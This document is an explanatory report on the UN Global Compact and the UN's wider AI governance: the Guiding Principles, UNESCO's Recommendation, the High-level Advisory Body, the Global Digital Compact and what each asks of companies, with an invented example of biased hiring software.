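# The UN Global Compact and the UN's wider governance of AI

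## The UN Global Compact and the UN's standards for companies before 2023

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary United Nations programme for companies. Member companies pledge to work towards ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to publish a report each year on what they have done. The programme opened in 2000, two decades before UN member states reached their first agreement on the ethics of artificial intelligence.

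The UN Global Compact, which companies join, is easily confused with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI that governments negotiated. They adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to a much broader text, the Pact for the Future. The Digital Compact's commitments apply to governments and are not legally binding.

Most of the UN's work on AI is done through governments or specialised agencies. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the International Telecommunication Union runs AI for Good, a programme of summits, standards work and training. These efforts also include expectations of companies. The usefulness of such expectations depends on who is accountable for them and whether anyone checks that companies meet them. The Global Compact has a record of more than 25 years that can be examined on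 both points.

### How the Global Compact works

Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, announced the Global Compact at the World Economic Forum in 1999, and it started work in July 2000. The political scientist John Ruggie designed it, and Georg Kell ran its office. It is a special initiative of the Secretary-General, who chairs its board, so his office is responsible for it rather than a treaty body. Ruggie (2004) explained in *Reconstituting the Global Public Domain* that its mandate comes from a General Assembly resolution.

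Under two of the Ten Principles, companies should respect human rights and not be complicit in abuses. Four cover labour (union rights, forced labour, child labour and discrimination), three cover the environment, and the last, on corruption, was added in 2004. In *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, Berliner and Prakash (2014) trace all ten to texts that governments had already agreed, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and describe the programme as translating states' promises into obligations for firms. The obligations are loose and include no numerical targets.

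Joining the UN Global Compact is easy. A company applies with a letter from its chief executive and pays an annual fee, which was capped at $20,000 in 2021, according to Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*. Only tobacco manufacturers were barred from joining.

To stay in the UN Global Compact, a company must file a Communication on Progress every year. The programme's *Integrity Measures Policy* of March 2024 sets the filing period as 1 April to 31 July. The document contains a statement of continued support from the company's top executive and either answers to an online questionnaire, which the programme prefers, or the company's own sustainability report. The programme posts each submission on its website, where it lists companies that miss the July deadline as "non-communicating". A company that has still filed nothing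 by 31 December loses its membership.

The Global Compact did not use that sanction until January 2008, when it removed 394 companies, according to CSRwire, a news service for corporate announcements. By June 2010 the total had passed 1,700. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* list had 16,095 names in August 2024, including non-business bodies. Many of the companies were small. *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020), an analysis of 15,853 current and former business participants, found that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to drop out than large or publicly traded ones, and that firms in countries with a local network were less likely to leave. The list therefore mostly reflects whether participants filed their reports, and it probably includes more small firms that had nobody to write one than large firms that had something to hide.

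According to the policy's first page, the programme has neither the mandate nor the resources to "monitor or measure participants' performance", and the office does not verify what companies write in their reports. Thrall mentions one partial exception, which is that firms in the higher membership tiers must meet extra requirements such as third-party audit reports.

The Global Compact's office has a procedure for complaints about "systematic or egregious" abuse. It first discards frivolous allegations. It then asks the company to send written comments to whoever complained, and may offer mediation or point the parties towards other channels, including the complaints procedure under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. If a company refuses to talk for two months, the office may mark it non-communicating. As a last resort, the office may expel a company for the abuse itself if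 the company has admitted it or a court or other competent body has found the company guilty. The office also reserves a broader right to remove a company whose presence damages the programme's reputation. Neither side should discuss the case in public during the process, even though the programme relies on outsiders to hold its members to account.

Membership figures for the UN Global Compact depend on the date and on who is counted. Ruggie counted 50 companies in July 2000 and nearly 1,500 in late 2004, and Thrall counted more than 10,000 firms in April 2020. At the start of 2026 the programme's chief executive, Sanda Ojiambo, wrote of "over 20,000 participating companies" in the *2026 Annual Letter to UN Global Compact Participants* (Ojiambo, 2026), while the UN Global Compact's page on its strategy for 2026 to 2030 gives "over 23,000" companies. The two figures may differ because the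 counts were made on different dates, or because only one includes firms behind on their reports. The programme's 2026 pages also give a figure of "more than 25,000 participants", which includes NGOs, business associations and other non-business bodies. The number of non-business participants can fall abruptly. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, found that it fell from 5,332 to 2,983 between two monthly bulletins. None of these totals is the number of companies that filed a report, which the UN Global Compact put at nearly 15,000 for 2024.

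### Whether joining changes what companies do

Since the programme's first years, critics have said it allows "bluewashing", in which a company uses the blue UN flag to distract from a poor record. The founders replied that they had never set out to build a regulator. In *The Theory and Practice of Learning Networks*, Ruggie (2002) described a deliberate choice of learning over regulation. Companies would submit accounts of what they had tried, and unions and NGOs would argue with them about it, in the hope that "good practices will help to drive out bad ones". In *Bluewashing Has Become a Very Risky Business*, an interview with Deen (2010), Kell likewise said that membership was "neither a seal of approval, nor a certification", and that the office had deliberately kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and improve.

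In 2004 Ruggie added the political argument that binding global rules for multinationals had no prospect of adoption at the time, and that voluntary schemes might eventually give the better firms a reason to want rules for the laggards. He accepted that some members were surely free riders, but said it would be just as surprising if all of them were as if none were, and that critics should carry some of the burden of proof.

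Researchers have since taken up that burden, with mixed results. An early study by Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010), *The Private Provision of Public Goods*, compared members and non-members among the world's 2,000 largest companies. Members were more likely to have a human rights policy and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations. Berliner and Prakash, who summarise the study, object that it does not account for selection, because firms that already care about these issues may be the ones that join. A written policy also does not show how a company treats people.

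In their own study, Berliner and Prakash try to avoid both problems. They follow 2,950 American firms, nearly all of them large and listed, from 2000 to 2010. They use ratings that score each firm on "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or a labour scandal in the supply chain. A firm can easily gain a strength, but it has to change its business to get rid of a concern. Earlier research had also found that the environmental concerns track real pollution, while the strengths do not. Berliner and Prakash compare how each member's scores changed after it joined with how non-members' scores changed over the same years.

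Firms that joined gained on average about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns relative to non-members. Both increases shrank by roughly a third to a half, but did not reverse, when the authors compared members only with firms of similar size and profits, or with such firms in the same sector. They call this pattern strategic shirking, in which members take the cheap steps and leave the costly ones.

These findings are uncertain, partly because only 42 of the 2,950 firms were members. Those 42 already had more concerns than other firms before they joined, and a company that expects trouble has a motive to join, so membership could look harmful even if it did no harm. To address this, the authors re-estimated the effect using only the part of membership that they could predict from how many other firms in the same sector had joined. The new estimates were three to five times larger, which suggests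 that this method may be too unreliable to give exact numbers. The claim that membership makes firms worse is therefore weaker than the claim that it did not make these firms better on anything expensive. The sample also contains no small or foreign firms.

Later work suggests that the effect of joining the Compact depends on the kind of company. Li and Wu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, used a database of reported incidents, such as pollution or labour abuse, for firms around the world from 2007 to 2015. Privately held firms had significantly fewer incidents after they joined, but publicly traded firms did not. Li and Wu think the most likely reason is a conflict between shareholders and others the company affects, and they report that selective entry and differences in media exposure do not explain the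 difference. This is less encouraging for AI, since Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are all publicly traded.

Thrall argues that researchers had been looking at the wrong outcomes. Adopting a policy is too easy to count as evidence, and cleaning up a global supply chain is too hard to expect soon after a firm joins the Compact. He chose an outcome of intermediate difficulty, whether a company replies publicly when a union or NGO accuses it of abuse. He used data from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an NGO that forwards such allegations to companies and publishes their replies or notes that they did not respond. Companies replied to 78 per cent of the 1,515 allegations against firms among the world's 2,000 largest. By his most conservative estimate, Compact members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to respond than non-members, with an uncertainty range of 5.2 to 24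 points.

A reply may be a flat denial. Thrall's explanation also differs somewhat from Kell's. Kell thought that membership put extra pressure on an accused company because it had made a public promise. Thrall thinks that the UN's name makes it easier for the company to answer, since it can present the incident as a lapse in otherwise decent conduct. He found that members cited the UN even when it was irrelevant to the allegation. The people complaining benefit because they at least get an answer, but this use of the UN's name is uncomfortably close to what the critics meant by bluewashing.

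Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that membership has modest effects. *Implementing Corporate Social Responsibility* (2018) found that longer-standing members had put the principles into practice more fully, but the effect was much smaller than practitioners' studies had suggested. A student thesis, *United Nations Global Compact: Practice what you sign?* (2025), covers large American and European companies from 2019 to 2023. Members scored higher than non-members throughout, but non-members improved faster. Firms that joined during the period improved somewhat afterwards, mostly on human rights and labour.

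The founders' reply answers the complaint that the Global Compact fails to police its members, since it never offered to. It is a weaker answer to the finding on costly conduct, because learning was supposed to change conduct too. The experience of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, also suggests that learning is not enough on its own. The programme at first had no outside checks, and its members did little that they would not have done anyway. It introduced third-party monitoring in 2005, and a later study cited by Berliner and Prakash found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. Such checks are rare, however. Thrall cites a count in which only 13 per cent of public-private initiatives had any capacity to monitor and 8 per cent had any capacity to enforce.

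### The Guiding Principles and human rights due diligence

By 2010 Ruggie, as the Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, was working on a more exacting set of standards, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whatever the state does, and victims need access to a remedy from both.

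The practical core for companies is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm to people's rights. The UN Global Compact's *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights* lays it out in six steps:

1. Adopt a policy commitment.
2. Assess actual and potential harm, and rank the risks by severity and likelihood.
3. Act on the findings, for instance through the terms of supplier contracts.
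4. Track whether the action works.
5. Report on it publicly.
6. Give people a way to complain and to obtain a remedy.

The Guiding Principles use the term "due diligence" only for the middle four steps and treat the policy and the remedy as separate duties.

Under the Ten Principles, a company that sells facial recognition software to police forces should avoid complicity in human rights abuses, but it can decide for itself how to do so. Due diligence requires it to find out which forces are buying the software, whom the software is likely to misidentify and what happens to those people, and then to change the product, the contract or the customer list. It also has to examine its business relationships, not only its own staff and premises. The responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, whereas the Ten Principles are only morally binding, and only on companies that have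 signed up to them.

Some people wanted to merge the two. Ruggie told the Global Compact's leaders' summit in June 2010 that "the age of declaratory CSR is over" (CSR is corporate social responsibility). That autumn, a review by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2010) proposed making due diligence the baseline for every participant's annual report. Under the 2024 policy, due diligence is still not a condition of membership. A company remains a member by filing a complete report, even if the report shows that it has done little. The programme's strategy for 2026 to 2030 lists due diligence among the things it will help companies do.

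The Guiding Principles have no inspectorate either. A UN working group of independent experts promotes them and can write to companies and governments about alleged abuses, but it cannot compel anyone to act. Their force has come from states that required due diligence by law, as France did in 2017 and Germany in 2021, in both cases only for large companies.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and its Business Council

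UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It sets out values and principles, such as human oversight, transparency and fairness, and policy areas in which governments should act. It is not a treaty, and although states report periodically to UNESCO on what they have done, there is no penalty for doing little.

The Recommendation is addressed mainly to governments, as both users and regulators of AI. It also offers guidance to private firms. Under one passage, worded much like the Guiding Principles, companies as well as states should build due diligence and oversight mechanisms for AI's effects on human rights. But most of the Recommendation reaches companies indirectly, through the laws, purchasing rules or guidance their own governments produce.

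The Recommendation's main new instrument is the ethical impact assessment. It examines one AI system over its life, whereas due diligence examines a company and its business relationships. It covers effects on the environment, work and society as well as on human rights. Under the Recommendation, governments should introduce frameworks for these assessments and set a procedure for them, above all for public authorities. In 2023 UNESCO published a questionnaire for carrying them out, aimed mainly at officials who are buying AI systems. The first questions cover the purpose of the project and whether a method without AI would be enough. A supplier is therefore likely to encounter the assessment as questions from a government customer, who can enforce it only by being prepared to abandon the purchase.

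UNESCO also works directly with companies through the Business Council for Ethics of AI, which Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica have co-chaired. It began as a forum for firms that develop or use AI in Latin America, where members share experience, work on applying the ethical impact assessment in business and contribute to discussions of regulation in the region.

Eight organisations made the firmest commitments in February 2024, when they signed an agreement at a UNESCO forum in Slovenia to apply the Recommendation's principles in their own work. Besides the two chairs, the signatories were Salesforce, Mastercard, Lenovo, LG AI Research, the Mexican firm INNIT and GSMA, the mobile operators' association. They agreed to carry out due diligence, to identify the harmful effects of their AI and to prevent, reduce or remedy them in line with national law. They also accepted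 that they need to assess risks once a system is in use, as well as test it before release. The signatories carry out these checks themselves, and UNESCO has no power to inspect them.

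## What the Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact asked of companies, 2023 to 2024

UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments began issuing principles and declarations on AI much faster after that release. In October 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how to govern the technology internationally. The United Nations chose the body's 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, companies and civil society, and one of the two co-chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. All members served in a personal capacity, so their agreements did not commit their employers.

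The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024, a few days before governments adopted the Digital Compact. The two texts overlap a good deal, but the Advisory Body could only make recommendations, while the Digital Compact is a political commitment by governments.

### What the Advisory Body found

The Advisory Body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none.

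They found poor coordination inside the UN as well. UN bodies and related organisations had produced 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Another 27 instruments, such as human rights treaties and labour conventions, might apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, but someone would still have to work out what they mean for AI.

For companies, the most important gap was in implementation. The Advisory Body wrote that accountability was often absent and that compliance "often rests on voluntarism". It suggested peer pressure, peer learning and work with the private sector, citing the UN's experience with the Guiding Principles for the last of these. It also wanted scientists and civil society to keep governments and companies honest about their claims. Ruggie designed the Global Compact around a similar combination of learning and outside criticism, and research on that programme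 gives little reason to expect this approach to produce costly changes in conduct.

The members also polled 348 AI experts in 68 countries. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months, and 74 per cent were concerned about inequalities such as the concentration of wealth and power in a few hands. Most of the people invited came from the networks of the organisers and the UN's technology envoy, so the poll is better evidence of opinion in those circles than among AI experts generally.

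### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, each with a somewhat different part for companies:

1. An international scientific panel would report every year on what AI can do and what risks it carries. Its members would be independent experts, so companies would have no seats of their own. The Advisory Body did hope that AI companies would share more information with outside researchers.
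2. A policy dialogue would meet twice a year. Governments would present their national approaches, and companies and civil society would contribute expertise. Participants could volunteer information about serious AI incidents.
3. Companies would join standards bodies, civil society and members of the scientific panel in an AI standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems.
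4. A network of training centres would give researchers, officials and social entrepreneurs access to expertise, computing power and data. Companies could host some of the network's fellows.
5. A global fund for AI would take contributions from companies as well as governments, either in money or in computing time, models and data.
6. A global framework for AI data would include common standards on where training data comes from and how developers use it.
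7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six proposals and consult companies, among others.

Companies would mostly be advisers and donors under this plan. None of the seven recommendations would require companies to carry out human rights due diligence, and none would let anyone inspect their systems. The data framework comes closest to a rule for AI developers, since standards on the origin of training data would affect how they build their models. The members went further elsewhere in the report, calling for "binding norms and measurable standards" for developers in a discussion of open and closed models. A footnote also raises a possible ban on uncontrollable AI systems as a subject for debate.

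The fund would have depended heavily on goodwill. The Advisory Body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including companies' contributions in kind. That was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. But it also reported that the private sector had given only $83,155 since 2017 to the Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN fund for the Sustainable Development Goals, and nothing in 2023. This is not an encouraging precedent, though AI companies might be more generous to a fund closer to their own business.

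### Why it did not propose an agency

Some organisations the Advisory Body consulted wanted a new institution with "muscle and teeth". Its members considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being. They were wary of the practical difficulty of building a large international institution, and preferred a network of small ones with light support from the Secretariat.

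They also reported an objection from the consultations that states would have to accept treaty obligations before any institution could monitor compliance or enforce them, and that the case for such powers over AI "as a technology was not yet made". The members added that global governance of every aspect of AI would be impossible and undesirable, because states' interests differ too much. But they wrote that if the risks became more acute, AI might require an institution with powers of verification and enforcement, and with remedies for people harmed.

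The point about treaties is sound for inspections and penalties, since an agency cannot enforce obligations that nobody has accepted, but it is weaker against milder checks. The UN could publish an independent assessment of a company's own safety reporting with the company's consent, without any treaty. The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 included reporting and peer review among the functions an international institution might perform, but the body's seven recommendations do not include such a review of companies.

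### What governments kept

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* at the Summit of the Future in New York. In paragraph 56, they committed to the scientific panel and the policy dialogue largely as proposed. They left the details to later negotiations and dropped the proposal that participants in the dialogue share information about AI incidents.

Paragraph 72 of the Global Digital Compact broadened the idea of an AI office, asking the Secretary-General to propose an office that would coordinate the UN's digital work in general and build on the staff of his technology envoy. It now exists as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET).

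The Global Digital Compact kept much less of the standards exchange. Paragraph 58 calls on standards organisations to work together on compatible AI standards that uphold safety and human rights, but it includes no register and no forum where companies and civil society would meet with the standards bodies.

The UN went on to develop both the capacity network and the fund, though in the Digital Compact governments had only encouraged partnerships on AI training and asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's idea of a fund into account. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) reports that the network had nominated centres in more than twenty countries, while a $3 billion fund was still a proposal in September 2026.

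Governments did not take up the framework for AI data, the recommendation that came closest to a rule for AI developers. Instead, in paragraph 48, they asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance in general. Their suggested topics include cross-border data flows and sharing the benefits of data, but not the origin of AI training data.

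### What the Digital Compact asks of companies

The Digital Compact partly makes up for this with direct requests to companies. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that assesses large companies, counted ten such requests and more than a hundred commitments by states for *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, a collection by Hendrix (2024). Governments "commit" to act themselves but only "call on" companies to do so.

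The table covers the requests that matter most for AI, together with those on standards, money and endorsement.

| Paragraph | Who should act | What governments ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | The private sector | Apply the Guiding Principles |
| 25(a) | Technology companies and developers | Respect human rights, with due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life |
| 25(b) | The same, and social media platforms | Prevent and reduce abuses online, be accountable for them and provide effective remedy |
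| 32(b) | Technology companies and developers | Develop accountability frameworks for the industry, with commitments to standards and auditable public reports |
| 36(c) | Technology companies and developers | Build safeguards into the training of AI models, and identify or label AI-generated material |
| 58 | Standards organisations | Cooperate on compatible AI standards |
| 63 | Mainly the private sector and philanthropy | Invest more in AI skills and resources for sustainable development |
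| 66 | The private sector, among others | Endorse the Digital Compact and help to carry it out |
| 67 | The private sector and philanthropy | Consider pledging money |

The human rights requests are the firmest because they rest on the Guiding Principles, which already apply to every company. Paragraph 25 of the Global Digital Compact also says that due diligence should cover the whole life of a technology. An AI developer would look for possible harm when choosing training data and keep looking after releasing the model. This is more than the Advisory Body asked of companies in any of its seven recommendations.

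Paragraph 32(b) has the most promising wording on checks. It refers to auditable reports, which an auditor could check, but does not require anyone to do so. Companies would also help to write the frameworks that define their own responsibilities, in consultation with governments and others.

The request on safeguards and labelling is vaguer about how much a company must do, since governments ask developers to "continue to develop solutions" and make their actions public. But outsiders can check some of the results without waiting for the company to report them, which is rarely possible with due diligence. For example, a researcher can test whether a company's image generator adds a watermark.

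Paragraph 4 limits the Digital Compact to "the non-military domain", so if a company sells the same model to a hospital and an army, the agreement covers only the sale to the hospital. The Advisory Body did address weapons, urging states to follow up on calls to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and to require manufacturers to carry out legal and technical reviews.

National governments are responsible for turning these requests into obligations. In the Digital Compact, they committed to set up safeguards against harm to human rights, including oversight and remedy (paragraph 23), and to take UNESCO's Recommendation into account in their approach to AI (paragraph 52). But each government carries out the agreement in line with its own policies and laws, so the same company could face a legal duty of due diligence in one country and only a request in another. The Secretary-General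 keeps an "implementation map" of what UN bodies and others contribute, but the Digital Compact doesn't assign anyone to check what individual companies do.

### Where the Global Compact stands

The Digital Compact never names the Global Compact, which seems an obvious candidate for some of this work because thousands of companies already file yearly reports with it on human rights. In paragraph 69, governments recognise the work of UN bodies on digital cooperation, "including but not limited to" the ITU, the UN's trade and development bodies (UNCTAD and UNDP) and UNESCO. They invite these bodies, and the UN human rights office, to support the agreement within their existing mandates. The wording allows the Global Compact to take part but gives it no particular task.

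The Global Compact is also missing from the Advisory Body's executive summary, where the members suggest roles for UN bodies in the policy dialogue. They suggest the ITU for standards, UNESCO for ethics and the human rights office for accountability on human rights. They name eight more bodies for work in particular sectors and leave that list open. The Global Compact does not appear among the bodies that might lend staff to the new AI office, or in the report's explicitly incomplete chart of selected UN documents relevant to AI, which includes UNICEF's guidance on AI for children and a World Health Organization guide to AI in health.

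Neither text includes a reason. One possible explanation is that the Advisory Body was mainly concerned with how governments and international organisations could work together, while the Global Compact is a programme for companies. As a result, a company in the Global Compact that wants to support the Digital Compact has to endorse it separately, through ODET, and nothing in the Digital Compact connects that endorsement to the company's Communication on Progress. Governments dealt with the private sector's accountability more generally in Action 55(c) of the Pact for the Future, outside the Digital Compact.

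### Reactions and endorsements

Civil society groups welcomed the references to human rights but worried about enforcement. Barbora Bukovská of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, wrote in Hendrix's collection that the agreement might be less effective with both companies and states because it was non-binding. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, thought governments had badly weakened the commitments on equity and redress during the negotiations, though she considered reaching any agreement something of a triumph. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called the text "weak and vague" and feared that new UN bodies would reduce the role of everyone except governments.

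Rydzak's main complaint was that the industry accountability frameworks were self-regulation by an industry with a poor record and few incentives to do it well. He still expected the agreement to be useful to people who put pressure on companies, and thought it could help companies too. A network operator ordered to cut off the internet could point to governments' promise in paragraph 29 to refrain from shutdowns.

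Lauren Compere of Boston Common Asset Management belonged to a group of 50 investors pressing 75 companies on the ethics of AI. She wrote that a global agreement would also let investors back a standard set of demands, many of which they were already making. But she too objected to letting companies lead in designing their own accountability. Shareholder pressure is one of the few outside checks that anyone proposed in 2024, although it works only where investors hold enough shares to be heard and care how companies respond.

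In an undated count, the World Benchmarking Alliance found that 71 of the 200 largest digital companies had AI principles, up from 52 the previous September. Just over half of the 71 included human rights considerations in their principles.

The International Chamber of Commerce and the U.S. Council for International Business, both business groups, are among the nearly 400 endorsers of the Digital Compact on a United Nations list dated 31 December 2024. The list also includes many charities, universities and small consultancies, and a few individuals. The best-known technology companies on it are the chip designer Arm, the Japanese IT firm NTT Data and the Russian security company Kaspersky. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek. Some of these companies may have endorsed the compact since.

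The total has grown. ODET reported more than 600 endorsements in *The Global Digital Compact Year 1*, its slides on progress in 2024 and 2025. It aimed for 1,000 by the end of 2025 and marked that target as "in progress" on an undated United Nations page about endorsements. These totals cover organisations of every kind, so they do not show how many companies have endorsed.

The large developers did show some support for the UN's goals. During the same General Assembly session, the US State Department launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI joined it, according to GovCon Exec, a trade publication. They promised to invest in AI that would advance the Sustainable Development Goals, but this did not commit them to the Digital Compact's requests on human rights and accountability.

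Endorsing the Digital Compact carries few obligations. Paragraph 66 does not require endorsers to report, whereas the Global Compact removes companies that file nothing. In December 2025 the UN opened a Digital Cooperation Portal where companies and others can describe their work on the Digital Compact's objectives, but Digital Watch, a service that follows digital policy, says submissions are voluntary.

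### The review in 2027

Governments will review the Digital Compact at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General will write a progress report for it, and companies and other stakeholders can contribute. Before then, the President of the General Assembly has to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead consultations on how the meeting will work.

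Schoemaker, who heads digital technology work at a United Nations University policy research centre, argues that the scope of the Digital Compact's review matters more than it appears to. A narrow review would go through the Digital Compact's paragraphs. A wide one could also assess arrangements outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the G7's code for AI developers, and give a say to countries that had no part in writing them.

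He also recommends peer review, and cites the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. If governments adopted that model for the Digital Compact, they could ask each other whether they had made due diligence compulsory for AI companies. They would need a separate procedure to check whether a particular company had carried it out.

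## The Global Compact's AI guidance and its task under the Pact for the Future, 2025 to 2026

The Global Compact began advising companies on AI before governments adopted the Digital Compact, and has continued without any instruction from them to do so. It has published a guide, helped run a forum, and gathered courses and other organisations' advice on one web page. It also coordinates a group that the Secretary-General set up to carry out Action 55(c) of the Pact for the Future, which concerns the private sector's contribution and accountability.

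### The guide with Accenture

The programme's main publication on AI is *Gen AI for the Global Goals*, a guide to generative AI that it wrote with the consultancy Accenture. The guide is undated. It mentions GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and cites only the Advisory Body's interim report, so it probably appeared between May and September 2024. Ojiambo was still citing it in her January 2026 letter to members.

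The world is on course to meet only 17 per cent of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments set for 2030. The guide argues that because companies account for more than 60 per cent of global GDP, they could speed up progress by using generative AI well. The technology can search unstructured documents, help staff interpret data, and draft text or training materials. The guide covers how companies can use these abilities to run operations, manage supply chains, design products and write sustainability reports.

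The evidence for this is nine case studies. In seven, the featured company built or sells the tool. Siemens, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and Accenture all appear with their own products. Accenture used its N-Tier Supply Chain Navigator to look for carbon emissions among a software company's 122,000 suppliers. None of the cases includes an independent evaluation. The most striking figure, that a maternal health app in India will identify more than 95 per cent of high-risk pregnancies, is an expectation for a pilot. According to a footnote, most companies were still checking what their tools had achieved, and the cases lean towards large firms in the global North.

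Accenture advises companies on AI and builds it for them, so it stands to gain if readers adopt the technology or decide they need help governing it. The finding that 97 per cent of executives expect generative AI to transform their industry comes from Accenture's own research. The guide is therefore better evidence of what suppliers hoped for in 2024 than of what AI had done for the Goals.

The advice on risk is more useful. Companies should first ask whether they need generative AI for the problem. They should list where they use it, put a team from several departments in charge, and decide in advance what would make them withdraw a system. They should test for bias and give users a way to report problems. As buyers, they should expect developers to disclose the social and environmental costs of their models and to have a way of remedying harm. Companies should also support clear regulation.

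But the guide is weak on how much risk is acceptable. The UN Global Compact and Accenture tell companies to manage risks in line with their own "risk tolerance". Under the Guiding Principles, a company should give priority to the most severe harm to people, however much risk it is willing to bear itself. The guide also tells buyers to do "due diligence" on AI suppliers, but this mostly means checks before a purchase, which are only part of the continuing process the Guiding Principles describe.

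### From the Doha forum to the Responsible AI Navigator

In December 2025 the Global Compact and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime held a forum in Doha on AI and corruption, alongside a meeting of the states that have joined the UN Convention against Corruption. Discussion focused mainly on AI as a tool for catching wrongdoing. The Compact reported that participants discussed using AI to flag suspicious transactions and uncover hidden networks, and how to use it responsibly in compliance work. The organisers also launched two initiatives on corruption in general: a Private Sector Platform, through which companies can contribute to the convention's work year-round, and an updated guide to anti-corruption programmes.

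AI has little place in the Global Compact's strategy for 2026 to 2030. Neither the Compact's summary of the strategy nor its announcement mentions AI. The Compact will concentrate its collective work on climate and nature, decent work and living wages, gender equality, and sustainable finance. AI could still come up under these subjects, since hiring software, for example, affects both decent work and gender equality. In her January letter, Ojiambo wrote that AI strains energy and water supplies but could help with sustainability if companies use it responsibly.

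The UN Global Compact's *Responsible AI Navigator* is a newer addition. The page has no date, but it cites a report from March 2026, so it is at least that recent in its present form. It offers five free online courses. Three are on AI and human rights, one is on investing in AI, and one is on generative AI and sustainable business. The rest of the page is a list of resources, several of which come from other parts of the UN or from the OECD:

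| Resource | Who is behind it | What it offers a company |
|---|---|---|
| B-Tech guidance | The UN human rights office | Advice on applying the Guiding Principles to technology |
| Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI | The OECD | A process for finding, preventing and accounting for harm linked to AI |
| Digital Compact | Governments | Requests on human rights, accountability and remedy |
| AI Company Data Initiative | The Thomson Reuters Foundation, with UNESCO | Figures on how companies govern AI |
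| UN AI Resource Hub | The ITU and other UN agencies | A directory of UN policies and tools on AI |

This helps a company that doesn't know where to begin, but some of the connections are weak. The entry on the Digital Compact leaves out the fact that companies can endorse it. UNESCO's Recommendation has no entry, so a reader would come across it only indirectly, for instance through the data initiative.

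The Navigator does not require members to take a course, follow any of the guidance or report whether they have done so. Such a requirement would most obviously belong in the Communication on Progress, but its 2026 questionnaire has no section on AI. The programme cut the questionnaire from 77 questions to 66 in 2025, and the most significant addition for 2026 concerns sustainable finance and emissions, according to an interview in Consultancy.eu's *Submitting the Communication on Progress to the UNGC* (2026).

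A company could describe its AI under the questions on risk assessment or due diligence, but neither question mentions AI specifically. The UN Global Compact's *CoP Guidebook* (2026), which contains the official instructions for these questions, defines due diligence much as the Guiding Principles do, but then weakens the definition. It treats risk assessment as the assessment of risks to the business, and states that a company is unlikely to go on to due diligence where it has judged a project or supplier to be low-risk. A company could easily skip due diligence on harmful AI this way, because software from a familiar supplier may pose little risk to the company that buys it but considerable risk to the people it classifies.

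### An example: software that ranks job applicants

In an invented case, a large retailer buys software that ranks applicants for shop jobs, and its managers interview only the top fifth. The vendor trained the software on other retailers' past hiring decisions. The software gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, many of whom are women who took time out to raise children. Both the retailer and the vendor belong to the Global Compact.

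Under the sixth of the Ten Principles, companies should uphold the elimination of discrimination in employment. This clearly applies to the retailer, which is doing the hiring. The vendor has not turned anyone down itself, but under the second principle it should avoid complicity in its customers' abuses. The Principles do not include a test for either company to run. The UN Global Compact's undated article *Artificial Intelligence and the Sustainable Development Goals* does warn, however, that models trained on unrepresentative data can make access to employment less equal.

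The Guiding Principles are more specific, and they would apply even if neither company had joined the Global Compact. Before buying the software and regularly afterwards, the retailer should check whether the ranking puts some groups at a disadvantage. If it does, the retailer should have it corrected or stop using it, and rejected applicants should have a way to complain and obtain a remedy. The vendor should also test the rankings itself and ask customers how they use them, because it chose the training data and its responsibility extends to harm linked to its products.

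In the Digital Compact, governments ask more of the vendor than of the retailer. They ask the vendor, as a technology developer, to carry out due diligence throughout the software's life and to help develop industry frameworks with auditable public reports. The retailer is covered by their general request that the private sector apply the Guiding Principles.

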